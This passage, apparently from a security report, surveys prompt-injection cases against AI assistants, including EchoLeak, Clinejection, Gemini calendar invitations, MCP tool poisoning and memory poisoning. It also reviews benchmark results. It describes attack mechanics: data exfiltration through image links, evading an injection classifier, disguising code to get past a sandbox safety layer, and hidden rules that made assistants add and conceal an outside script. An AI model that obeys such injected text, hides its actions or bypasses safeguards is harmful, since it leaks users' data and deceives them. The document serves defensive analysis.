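The mistaken belief is easier to identify in SearchLeak. Taler (2026) explains that the designers meant the `q` parameter for searches in everyday language, but Copilot also followed its contents as instructions. A stranger's search terms can normally do no worse in a conventional search engine than bring up unwanted results, but here they could tell the model what to do with the emails it found.

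To get the data out, the attacker needed two older kinds of web flaw. Copilot's page displayed the answer as the model wrote it but neutralised web markup only at the end. By then, the browser had already requested an image whose address contained the stolen text. The page's rules limited which sites could supply images, but they allowed Microsoft's Bing, whose image-search feature fetches any address it receives, including the attacker's.

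Taler says that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. The fact that it patched SearchLeak therefore does not show whether `q` can still carry instructions to the model. Taler's team was surprised that the technique worked in the enterprise product, which is supposed to have additional safeguards. Their surprise seems justified, because Microsoft had known since the previous August about a problem with a parameter of the same name in Copilot Personal. Yet The Next Web reports that SearchLeak received its number, CVE-2026-42824, only on 4 June 2026.

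RovoBlast followed the same pattern at another company, Atlassian, whose assistant Rovo searches and acts across its workplace software and connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* says that a crafted link placed an attacker's instructions in the victim's session, and that Rovo's own browsing agent then sent company data to the public web. Varonis published the finding on 7 August 2026, and Atlassian has fixed the vulnerability. Here too, someone asked the assistant what it could read, and Rovo listed databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives as well as the connected services.

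loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* describes what looks like the same flaw as RovoBlast. The report appears on Bugcrowd, a site through which companies pay people who report vulnerabilities, and Atlassian paid $6,000 for it. If `rovoChatPrompt` is the parameter in RovoBlast, the designers almost certainly expected its contents to reach the model, because its name describes a prompt for the chat, but they were mistaken about who would write that prompt. Varonis' *RovoBlast* connects the flaw to Reprompt and calls the shared pattern "Parameter-to-Prompt".

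The two browser cases date from 2025. LayerX, a browser-security company, reported in October that a link could make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser take instructions from the query string and look in its memory and connected accounts instead of searching the web. The agent could then encode the data and send it to an outside server. In response to LayerX's report, Perplexity said it saw no security impact.

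HashJack, which the network-security company Cato Networks reported in November, used the fragment, the part of a link after the # sign. An attacker could add instructions there in a link to any honest website. The site would load as usual, and when the user asked the browser's assistant a question about the page, the assistant passed the model the full address, including the instructions. Website operators had good reason to disregard the fragment, since their servers never receive it, although scripts within a page can read it. Cato found that the method failed against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Operator, which suggests that an assistant's vulnerability depended on what its code put into the context. Perplexity and Microsoft changed their products. Google classed the behaviour as intended and did not plan a fix.

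In the HashJack case, the companies disagree about who is responsible. Google's position is defensible if the fragment is seen as more untrusted text, like the page itself, that the model should already resist. But a user who has checked that a link leads to a reputable site has some reason to trust what the assistant reads there, and a stranger can use the fragment to exploit that trust without altering the site.

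### How far the reports can be trusted

All six reports come from companies that sell security products. Varonis sells software that monitors prompts, responses and data access in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its CoSnitch report ends with an offer of a demonstration and a free risk assessment. Varonis also has a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft, a partner that promotes Varonis' products to its customers.

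This interest probably affects the tone and choice of targets more than the central facts. For example, Varonis describes the planted memory as "persisting forever", although it later explains that users can delete it in their settings. But Varonis would gain little by inventing a flaw that Microsoft could check, and Microsoft's record marks the report as confirmed. Atlassian also accepted and paid for the `rovoChatPrompt` report. CometJacking has weaker support because the affected company disputed that the finding mattered.

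A confirmed report of this kind is good evidence that a channel existed and that someone could use it. One working link refutes the claim that prompts always come from the user. The severity scores that accompany such reports are less reliable. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

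These reports can't show how many channels remain. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time starting from emails and requiring no click. This could mean that many channels remain, or that many researchers are now examining one popular product.

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate the size of an animal population from two partial counts, and the same method works for flaws. If one team finds 6 flaws and a second team, working independently, finds 5, of which 2 are the same, the estimate is $6 \times 5 / 2 = 15$. Nobody can currently do this calculation for URL parameters, because the companies publish their successes but not everything they tried. They also read one another's work (Taler credits earlier findings by Tenable on ChatGPT and by LayerX on Perplexity), so they tend to look in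 the same places. That would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, but it also says the attack looked to security tools like Copilot fetching an ordinary web page, so it might well have missed any exploitation. Microsoft's "Exploited:No" deserves more weight because the browser sends the query string to Microsoft's servers, and the company could have searched its logs, if it kept them, for links that contained both parameters. The record doesn't show whether it did. The website named in a HashJack link couldn't find the attack in its logs, because the fragment never reaches it. Only the assistant's maker could look for the fragment, and only if it had kept a copy of the context.

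## Case reports: messages, documents and repositories written by outsiders

Every attack through a link needed someone to follow the link. An outsider can instead put text in an email, a meeting invitation or a bug report and wait for a model to read it. People have used these systems for years, and it is well known who can write to them.

### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the software searches the organisation's own material (the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history) and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how an email from any outside address could enter the context this way. Ravia's team was then part of Aim Security, which sold protection for AI systems, and is now part of Cato Networks.

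Copilot could retrieve the email without the user opening it, once the user asked about something the email appeared to cover. A short email would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections, each with a heading on a common office topic, such as leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Ravia, who did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, reports that this simple method succeeded for various topics but gives no success rate.

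Microsoft had expected hostile emails and used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's human recipient and never mentioning AI. Office emails often contain instructions to the recipient, so a classifier strict enough to block this attack would probably block a lot of ordinary mail.

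The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information from its context into an image address, the same exfiltration method as in SearchLeak. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but missed those written in a less common syntax. The page's limits on image sources did not prevent this, because a permitted Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address on request.

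Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) stress that the attacker needed only one email and no login.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim published on 11 June. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Ravia, who had tested the attack, knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented it, although the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* implies that a different setting would have helped.

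Aim presented EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, although the user still has to ask Copilot something. Rehberger describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email. It was discovered in February 2024 and then disclosed to Microsoft. Copilot searched the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before it heard about EchoLeak. Willison (2025) says he had already seen this type of attack in a dozen products.

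### ReLeak

The three ReLeak attacks, which the same research group published in December 2026, entered Copilot the same way as EchoLeak but used new routes to send data out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists these routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. In the image version, the data reached the attacker's server through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The code version bypassed a documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code.

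Microsoft issued patches on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a reason to say this, but the claim has some support because Copilot could still follow instructions in a stranger's email more than a year after Microsoft patched EchoLeak. As long as that is true, every feature that can send data out needs its own protection.

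### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Copilot retrieves an email only if it matches the user's question, whereas a calendar entry only has to fall in the right week to be retrieved. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini web and mobile applications and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant fetched the titles and the instructions entered its context. The researchers also carried out some attacks through email subject lines.

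A calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation appears. Users can choose to see invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default, although they offer no figures. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The privacy warning is fair, but it could discourage people from choosing a setting that would keep strangers' text away from the model.

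In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator talks to the user and hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context is private, which should have contained the damage from text planted in calendar event titles. The text still reached the orchestrator because the user had asked for the titles and the calendar agent had to send them back. Many of the titles contained an instruction to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". The harmful action then came one message later and appeared to be a response to the user.

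In these tests Gemini opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler and deleted a calendar event. On Android phones it could also launch other applications. It joined a Zoom meeting that streamed the user's video, and it opened a web address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings.

The paper lists 14 scenarios in five classes: poisoning the current conversation, poisoning long-term memory, misusing the tools of the agent that reads the text, starting a different agent, and starting another application. According to the abstract, the researchers demonstrated all 14, but in the text they describe testing only 11. Of the other three, phishing is an extension of the spam test, the disinformation scenario relies on an earlier demonstration by someone else, and the worm is an argument about what the email attack could become.

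| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical (4) | Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm |
| Very high (2) | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High (4) | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, controlling lights, locating the user |
| Medium (3) | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low (1) | Disinformation |

The paper's headline figure is 73% of threats rated high or above, but 10 of 14 is 71%. The published figure matches 11 of 15, which would result from counting the video attack twice, once for the invitation and once for the email.

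Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. For most of the scenarios, the scores given in the text work out as

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". This measures how easy an attack is for someone who wants to attempt it. It says nothing about how many people do.

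Nassi and colleagues then re-estimated the likelihood, assuming that Google had added five safeguards. The scores became 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, and every risk fell to medium or lower. This result is sensitive to small scoring changes because the "unlikely" band ends at 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the six most serious scenarios to a high rating. The original ratings are less sensitive, since taking a point off each scenario's total would still leave the same ten at high or above.

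The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google says that before the paper came out, it added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had been used to open a window. None of these measures keeps event titles out of the context, and an assistant needs the titles to read out the week's events. The planted event also stays in the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which re-analyses the attack, notes that the event's text can take effect again whenever a question about the calendar retrieves it, though not reliably.

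### Issue titles and automated builds

In automated software development, a model can run without anyone asking it a question. GitHub hosts many public projects, and anyone with an account can usually open an issue or propose a change to the code, called a pull request. When this happens, GitHub Actions runs the project's scripts, known as workflows, for example to test the change. Some projects now use agents in these workflows to sort issues and review changes.

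Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that outsiders could inject instructions into workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub's own AI service. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, says the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Underhill (2025) covered the finding on 4 December 2025 in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. Google's repository for Gemini CLI had the flaw, and Google patched it within four days. Because Google makes the agent, ignorance of how it works is unlikely to explain the flaw.

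Seventeen days after Underhill's article, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations, added a workflow with the same weakness. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that whenever anyone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude Code with the issue's title in the prompt and permission to run commands. Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository, using a title written to look like an error message, and the agent installed the package he had chosen in every attempt.

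Cline had limited the agent's permissions on GitHub, but workflows in the same repository could share a cache, a store of files that later runs reuse to save time. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache, and the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version would load them. That workflow held the tokens (secret keys) for publishing releases, and the same tokens worked for the main version. GitHub had also made the attack easier on 20 November 2025, when it began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day, which allowed an attacker to replace the files within minutes.

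Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and wrote to the company several more times without a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow that day, 50 days after adding it. Cline later told him its response time had been "unacceptable". It also said it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. A vulnerability database entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), also attributes the 17 February release to a compromised token.

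Accounts of the credential theft differ. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's post, but the workflow had been removed by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft to 27 January, which would explain how the attacker still had a working token. It traces the attack to issue titles and says the evidence is consistent with a researcher's demonstration. Khan found signs of tampering in workflow runs from 31 January onwards and called the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but was not sure.

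The number of victims is also uncertain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts machines in its headline but reports about 4,000 downloads in its text. One machine can download a package several times, and automated systems download packages too. Even so, real users got software they had not asked for. As far as the companies know, that did not happen in any of the other cases here.

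Other projects have similar workflows. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports AI actions in thousands of public workflows, with unsafe settings in repositories that have more than 200,000 stars in total. Stars are users' bookmarks, so a few popular projects could account for most of that total. A count of unsafe repositories would be more useful. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) provides software to test such settings by running real workflows in temporary repositories, whereas earlier benchmarks only simulated the agent's tools.

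### ChatMate

Users often give documents to the assistant on purpose. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts when someone asks Copilot about a malicious document. Hidden text in the document led Copilot to run code. Lahav works for Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data-security company.

Copilot can write and run Python programs, for example to make charts or do calculations, in a sandbox with no network access. A safety layer refused code that inspected the sandbox, but it usually accepted the same code when the researchers compressed it and presented it as a speed test. In rare cases, Copilot unpacked the code first and declined to run it. The researchers eventually escaped from the sandbox to the machine that hosted it, and from there opened a live connection to the victim's Copilot session. They could type a prompt, read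 Copilot's full answer, drawn from the victim's Microsoft 365 data, and decide what to ask next.

The document was the first input, and the attack then created a second input channel, the live connection. A list of every field in every document would not have included this channel. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Lahav calls the technique "remote prompt execution" and says that ChatMate is the first publicly documented case, while conceding that Reprompt used a closely related loop.

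Documents had carried injected instructions well before this. Google added AI features to Google Docs in 2023, and on 22 June of that year it received a report that a document could make those features produce a scam message. Rehberger wrote in 2024 that the problem was still unresolved. He also showed that instructions can be written to take effect for only one person, since Copilot has access to its user's name and job title. If the instructions were meant for the chief executive, a tester who opened the document from an ordinary account would see nothing wrong.

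### Old fields and new readers

When only people and calendar software read event titles, the worst a title could do was mislead or upset someone. After Google connected the calendar to a model that could operate windows, a stranger could use the same title field to open one. This suggests that, in general, a harmless field becomes an input when someone attaches a model to an existing system and nobody reconsiders who can write to the field. Often the team that attaches the model is not the one that designed the field.

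The Cline incident has the clearest division of responsibility. GitHub designed the issue title field, Anthropic supplied the agent, and Cline's developers connected the two. GitHub had no reason to restrict what people put in titles, and Anthropic could not know what each project would put in its prompts. Separate teams may have played a role at Google and Microsoft, but this is a guess based on email and calendars being much older than the assistants that now read them.

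But Cline's developers can't have overlooked the issue title, because they wrote the field's name into the prompt. They also chose a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent. They knew about the channel but misjudged what it could lead to, partly because of a shared cache unrelated to issues.

EchoLeak fits the explanation less well. Phishing had already made email a known risk. Microsoft built Copilot to read email and put a classifier in front of the model, so it had evidently planned for this channel. It may have paid too much attention to the fact that only employees could use Copilot, and too little to the fact that anyone could email them. ReLeak can't be explained by an overlooked input, since EchoLeak had been public for more than a year. In ChatMate, the user asks about the document itself. A complete list of fields would probably not have prevented any of these three attacks.

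Willison explains EchoLeak differently. He argues that a system is in danger when it combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". This explanation accounts for all three Copilot cases and the stolen meeting titles. It also suggests why blocking one way of sending data out at a time has not been enough. It does not cover the opened windows or the deleted event, where no private data had to leave and the attacker needed only a model that read outside text and had a tool that could take actions.

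Willison's conditions help a team decide which of its known channels are dangerous. The integration explanation helps it decide when to look for channels again, which is whenever someone connects a model to another system or gives it a new permission. Neither explanation shows how often such a connection goes wrong, since a team that connected a model to a calendar and handled the event titles safely would not appear in any vulnerability database.

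## Case reports: tool descriptions, configuration files and memory

Developers expect strangers to write emails and issue titles, but they are less likely to suspect text that guides an assistant's work, such as a tool description, a project's instruction file or the assistant's saved notes. Outsiders can write to all three, and the model may read them before the user's first message.

### How a tool description reaches the model

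Suppose the theatre's assistant gets its calendar tool from an outside company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. When a session starts, the assistant's software sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, its description, and a schema that lists its parameters and can describe them. The software adds this text to the model's context. If the model later generates a call to the tool, the software sends a separate `tools/call` request and adds the result to the context.

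Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that a tool description is free text with no length limit or content rules. They examined the code of eleven frameworks (libraries for building agents) and found that all of them pass descriptions to the model without checking their content.

The calendar company can therefore write to the model in every session, even when the manager asks only about her email. A tester who records what each tool returns would miss this text, because it arrives before any tool runs.

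### Invariant Labs' demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks made through tool descriptions. The company, which sells security products for agents, connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions for the model to read the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) and a settings file, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window hid most of the input, including the key.

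In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false rules about how to use the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The model did not need to call the adding tool, so a user who checked which tools had run would have seen only the trusted one.

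Invariant Labs also warned about "rug pulls", in which a server provides a harmless tool description and changes it after the user approves it. Neither experiment tested this, but the protocol allows it because the server generates a new reply each time the software requests the list of tools.

The developers had treated tool descriptions as documentation, but the model also took instructions from them. The protocol advises distrusting descriptions unless they come from a trusted server, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a user who approves a server has just decided to trust it. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description, detecting changes to it, and controlling the flow of data between servers. Ten days later, the company launched a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025), so it had a commercial interest in the problem it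 reported.

### How often models comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later measured how often such attacks work. It added poisoned tool descriptions to 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, giving 1,348 test cases. Each case paired a harmless user request with a description containing instructions to misuse one of the server's legitimate tools. The paper counted an attack as successful if the model requested the harmful call, whether or not the call ran.

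Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with rates from 5.1% for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Attacks meant to change one detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks meant to make the model do something unrelated (26.7% or 36.7%, depending on the trigger).

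The same researchers moved attack texts from an older benchmark into tool descriptions; the benchmark had placed them in tool results. On one model, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that text in a description has to specify when it applies, because the model reads other material after the description and before it acts. If they are right, a team that tests its email channel with a standard set of attacks learns little about how vulnerable its tool descriptions are.

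Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, ran a larger test in July 2026. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in twelve setups: the eleven frameworks and direct use of OpenAI's interface. The tools really ran, and a test server recorded what reached it. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%), and the success rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
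|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The runs counted as successful had one of three outcomes. In 255 runs, or 2.8% of all valid runs, the planted secret verifiably reached the test server. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the model made a call that served the attack, but the server received nothing. Most of those calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request and sent no data, so working tools would probably have leaked the secret in more than 2.8% of valid runs.

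The 2025 study concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The newer results don't support this as a general rule. Anthropic's newest models were below 2% and its previous ones above 12%, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2.

Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first study and 3.6% in the second. This large gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the attack texts and the software around the model. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model did the tasks without an attack, so a model that often failed to use tools would look resistant. Their scenarios came from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training.

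The framework usually mattered much less than the model. Nine of the twelve setups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reused a name. That rule is useful, but it does not check the content of tool descriptions.

An attack can succeed even when the model warns about it. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

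### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what the server provides. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit said that the application should review tool calls. Microsoft, which makes the AutoGen framework, and deepset, which makes Haystack, replied that these products treat MCP servers as trusted. However, deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

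Each of these answers is reasonable for its product. A general-purpose library can't verify that a calendar company's description is honest. Together, though, they leave the checking to whoever builds or configures the application, who may well assume that the framework has already done it.

There is little evidence that attackers use this channel. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no overtly poisoned descriptions. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories, and it looked for known patterns. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried a pattern scanner on their own 45 attacks, it caught 20. Crude poisoning therefore seems rare in the registry, but the scan can't establish much about carefully disguised text.

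### Instruction files and skills

Coding assistants also take instructions from rules files in the project they are working on. These files specify, for example, which style to follow or which tests to run, and a programmer who copies a stranger's project gets its rules files too. Apostol (2025) writes in *New GitHub Copilot and Cursor Vulnerability Allows Weaponizing the AIs* that developers share rules files widely in public repositories and rarely check their security thoroughly.

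*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes the "Rules File Backdoor", an attack in which researchers at the security company Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file. SC Media reports that when the researchers asked for a web page, both GitHub Copilot and Cursor added a script from an outside source. Neither assistant mentioned the script in its reply, because the hidden instructions prohibited it. The attack worked because programmers tend to see a rules file as a list of preferences and trust what their editor shows them.

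Cursor replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its platform. MSSP Alert's *Novel Attack Technique Weaponizes AI Code Editors* reports that both companies stressed that users are responsible for reviewing generated code. A careful reviewer could notice an unexpected script, but removing it from one page would leave the rules file unchanged, and the assistant could add the script to the next page.

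Skills are a similar channel in personal agents. They are packages of instructions, often with code, that users install to give an agent a new ability. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill in OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. The skill silently replaced a legitimate function, so an ordinary user request produced the attacker's output. OpenClaw loads add-ons without strictly checking whether they have been altered, and users can turn off its signature checks.

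The researchers demonstrated this on their own system. They also cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-written skills. That figure includes careless mistakes, such as exposing a password, so it does not measure how many skills are malicious.

OpenClaw's designers could have listed "skills" as an input channel but could not have reviewed their contents, because other people wrote many of them after the agent's release.

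### Memory as a delayed channel

Text saved in an agent's notes can affect what the agent does long after it first read the text. Suppose the theatre's assistant reads a web page in March that gives a false new address for sending artwork to the print shop, and saves the address as a note. In June, the manager asks the assistant to send the shop a poster. The June session contains only her message, her poster and the assistant's notes, with no email or web page from a stranger, yet the assistant sends the poster to the wrong address. By then, the original web page may no longer exist.

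Deng and colleagues planted a false rule in the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that then used the rule to refuse harmless requests in later sessions.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied the process more systematically. They identify four ways in which text gets into long-term memory:

1. The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
2. The developer's system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model decides what qualifies.
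3. The software summarises a long session, or one that is ending, and keeps the summary.
4. The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable skill.

An outsider needs no access to the memory itself for any of these. Text in a document that the agent reads can be enough.

The researchers also list nine weaknesses that make this possible. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or identify a passage's source. Two more are in the prompts, which often contain vague rules about what to save and lack an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted material when summarising.

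The other five of the nine weaknesses concern the system around the model. All sources share one context, and the software saves notes without checking them. An outsider can trigger a summary by supplying a long text. New skills go into memory without inspection, and an agent that refines its own skills may build further steps on a malicious one. Some of these weaknesses overlap (the missing check on skills is a special case of the missing check on notes), so fixing one may partly fix another, and the count of nine is approximate.

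### Testing two agents with memory

Dash and colleagues wrote 3,240 test cases and tried them on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. In each test, the agent first did a task that involved the attacker's text, and the researchers checked whether the attacker's message was in its memory afterwards. If it was, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the message affected the response. A separate language model judged the results, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

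In the table, "saved" is the share of all tests in which the message got into memory, and "used" is the share of saved messages that affected the later session.

| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tells the agent to save a note | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Tells it to save a note once the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
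| Repeats a claim so that a summary will include it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact or policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Describes a successful past task that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a harmful step to a task that becomes a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

An attack has to pass both stages to do harm. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

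The researchers attribute the difference to the design of the two memories. Hermes saves notes more readily and puts them into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its notes only when the model decides to search them. This explanation is plausible, but the agents differ in several ways, and the experiment didn't vary them one at a time.

Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, which had the fifth-highest rate of the 18 models in Shaikh and Montaruli's test of tool descriptions. All these numbers might well be lower with a more resistant model. The tests for email, Slack and web browsing also put the attacker's text in a labelled block beside the user's request, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

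Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as an order to save something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. A sentence that gives a new address for artwork contains no suspicious command, so a filter could detect the attack only by comparing that address with the print shop's real one.

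### CoSnitch's memory flaw

CoSnitch included a flaw of this kind in a product already in use, and the flaw did not depend on the `autorun` link. Varonis built a web page with an ordinary article and a hidden paragraph that told Copilot to add something to its memory. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot saved the attacker's text and returned a normal-looking summary. The product treated the page as material to summarise, but the model could also follow instructions in it.

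In one test, the planted note made Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Notes like this remain after the usual responses to a break-in, such as changing the password, ending all open sessions and setting up the device again. Varonis says the only record of the change was in Copilot's memory settings, which few users look at.

As with `autorun`, the details come mostly from Varonis. Varonis does not say whether Microsoft, when it patched CoSnitch, looked for notes that attackers might already have planted. A patch that only blocks new notes would leave old ones in place.

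### A threat model drawn before launch

Suppose the theatre's developers finish their threat model on the day the assistant launches. It lists the calendar server, and someone has read the tool's description and found it harmless. A month later, the calendar company has rewritten the description, the manager has installed a skill, and the assistant has saved forty notes. The diagram is still correct and the developers haven't changed any code, but the model now reads instructions that nobody on the team has seen. The developers made no decision that someone could have reviewed, whereas the compiler in Hardy's story became dangerous after the company decided to give it a new permission.

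Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised descriptions, software packages or web addresses. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can tell a routine move from a takeover.

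*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports a much lower rate, with 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one version, cover more kinds of change and span up to eleven months. The servers in Kraishan's 51.1% make up 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry.

Neither study measures tool descriptions, the text that matters most. The registry holds a short summary of each server, but Kraishan found that it doesn't store tool descriptions. A server can therefore rewrite them without leaving a trace in the registry.

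A team also has to decide when to check again. Bharti tested rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often. This caught only about 20% of the already-known servers whose descriptions changed next, mainly because few servers had any history of such changes. Bharti recommends checking a description as soon as it changes, with regular sweeps to cover new servers. A changed tool description or a newly installed skill is also a better reason to revisit a threat model than the date of its annual review.

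### What signing, pinning and review can do

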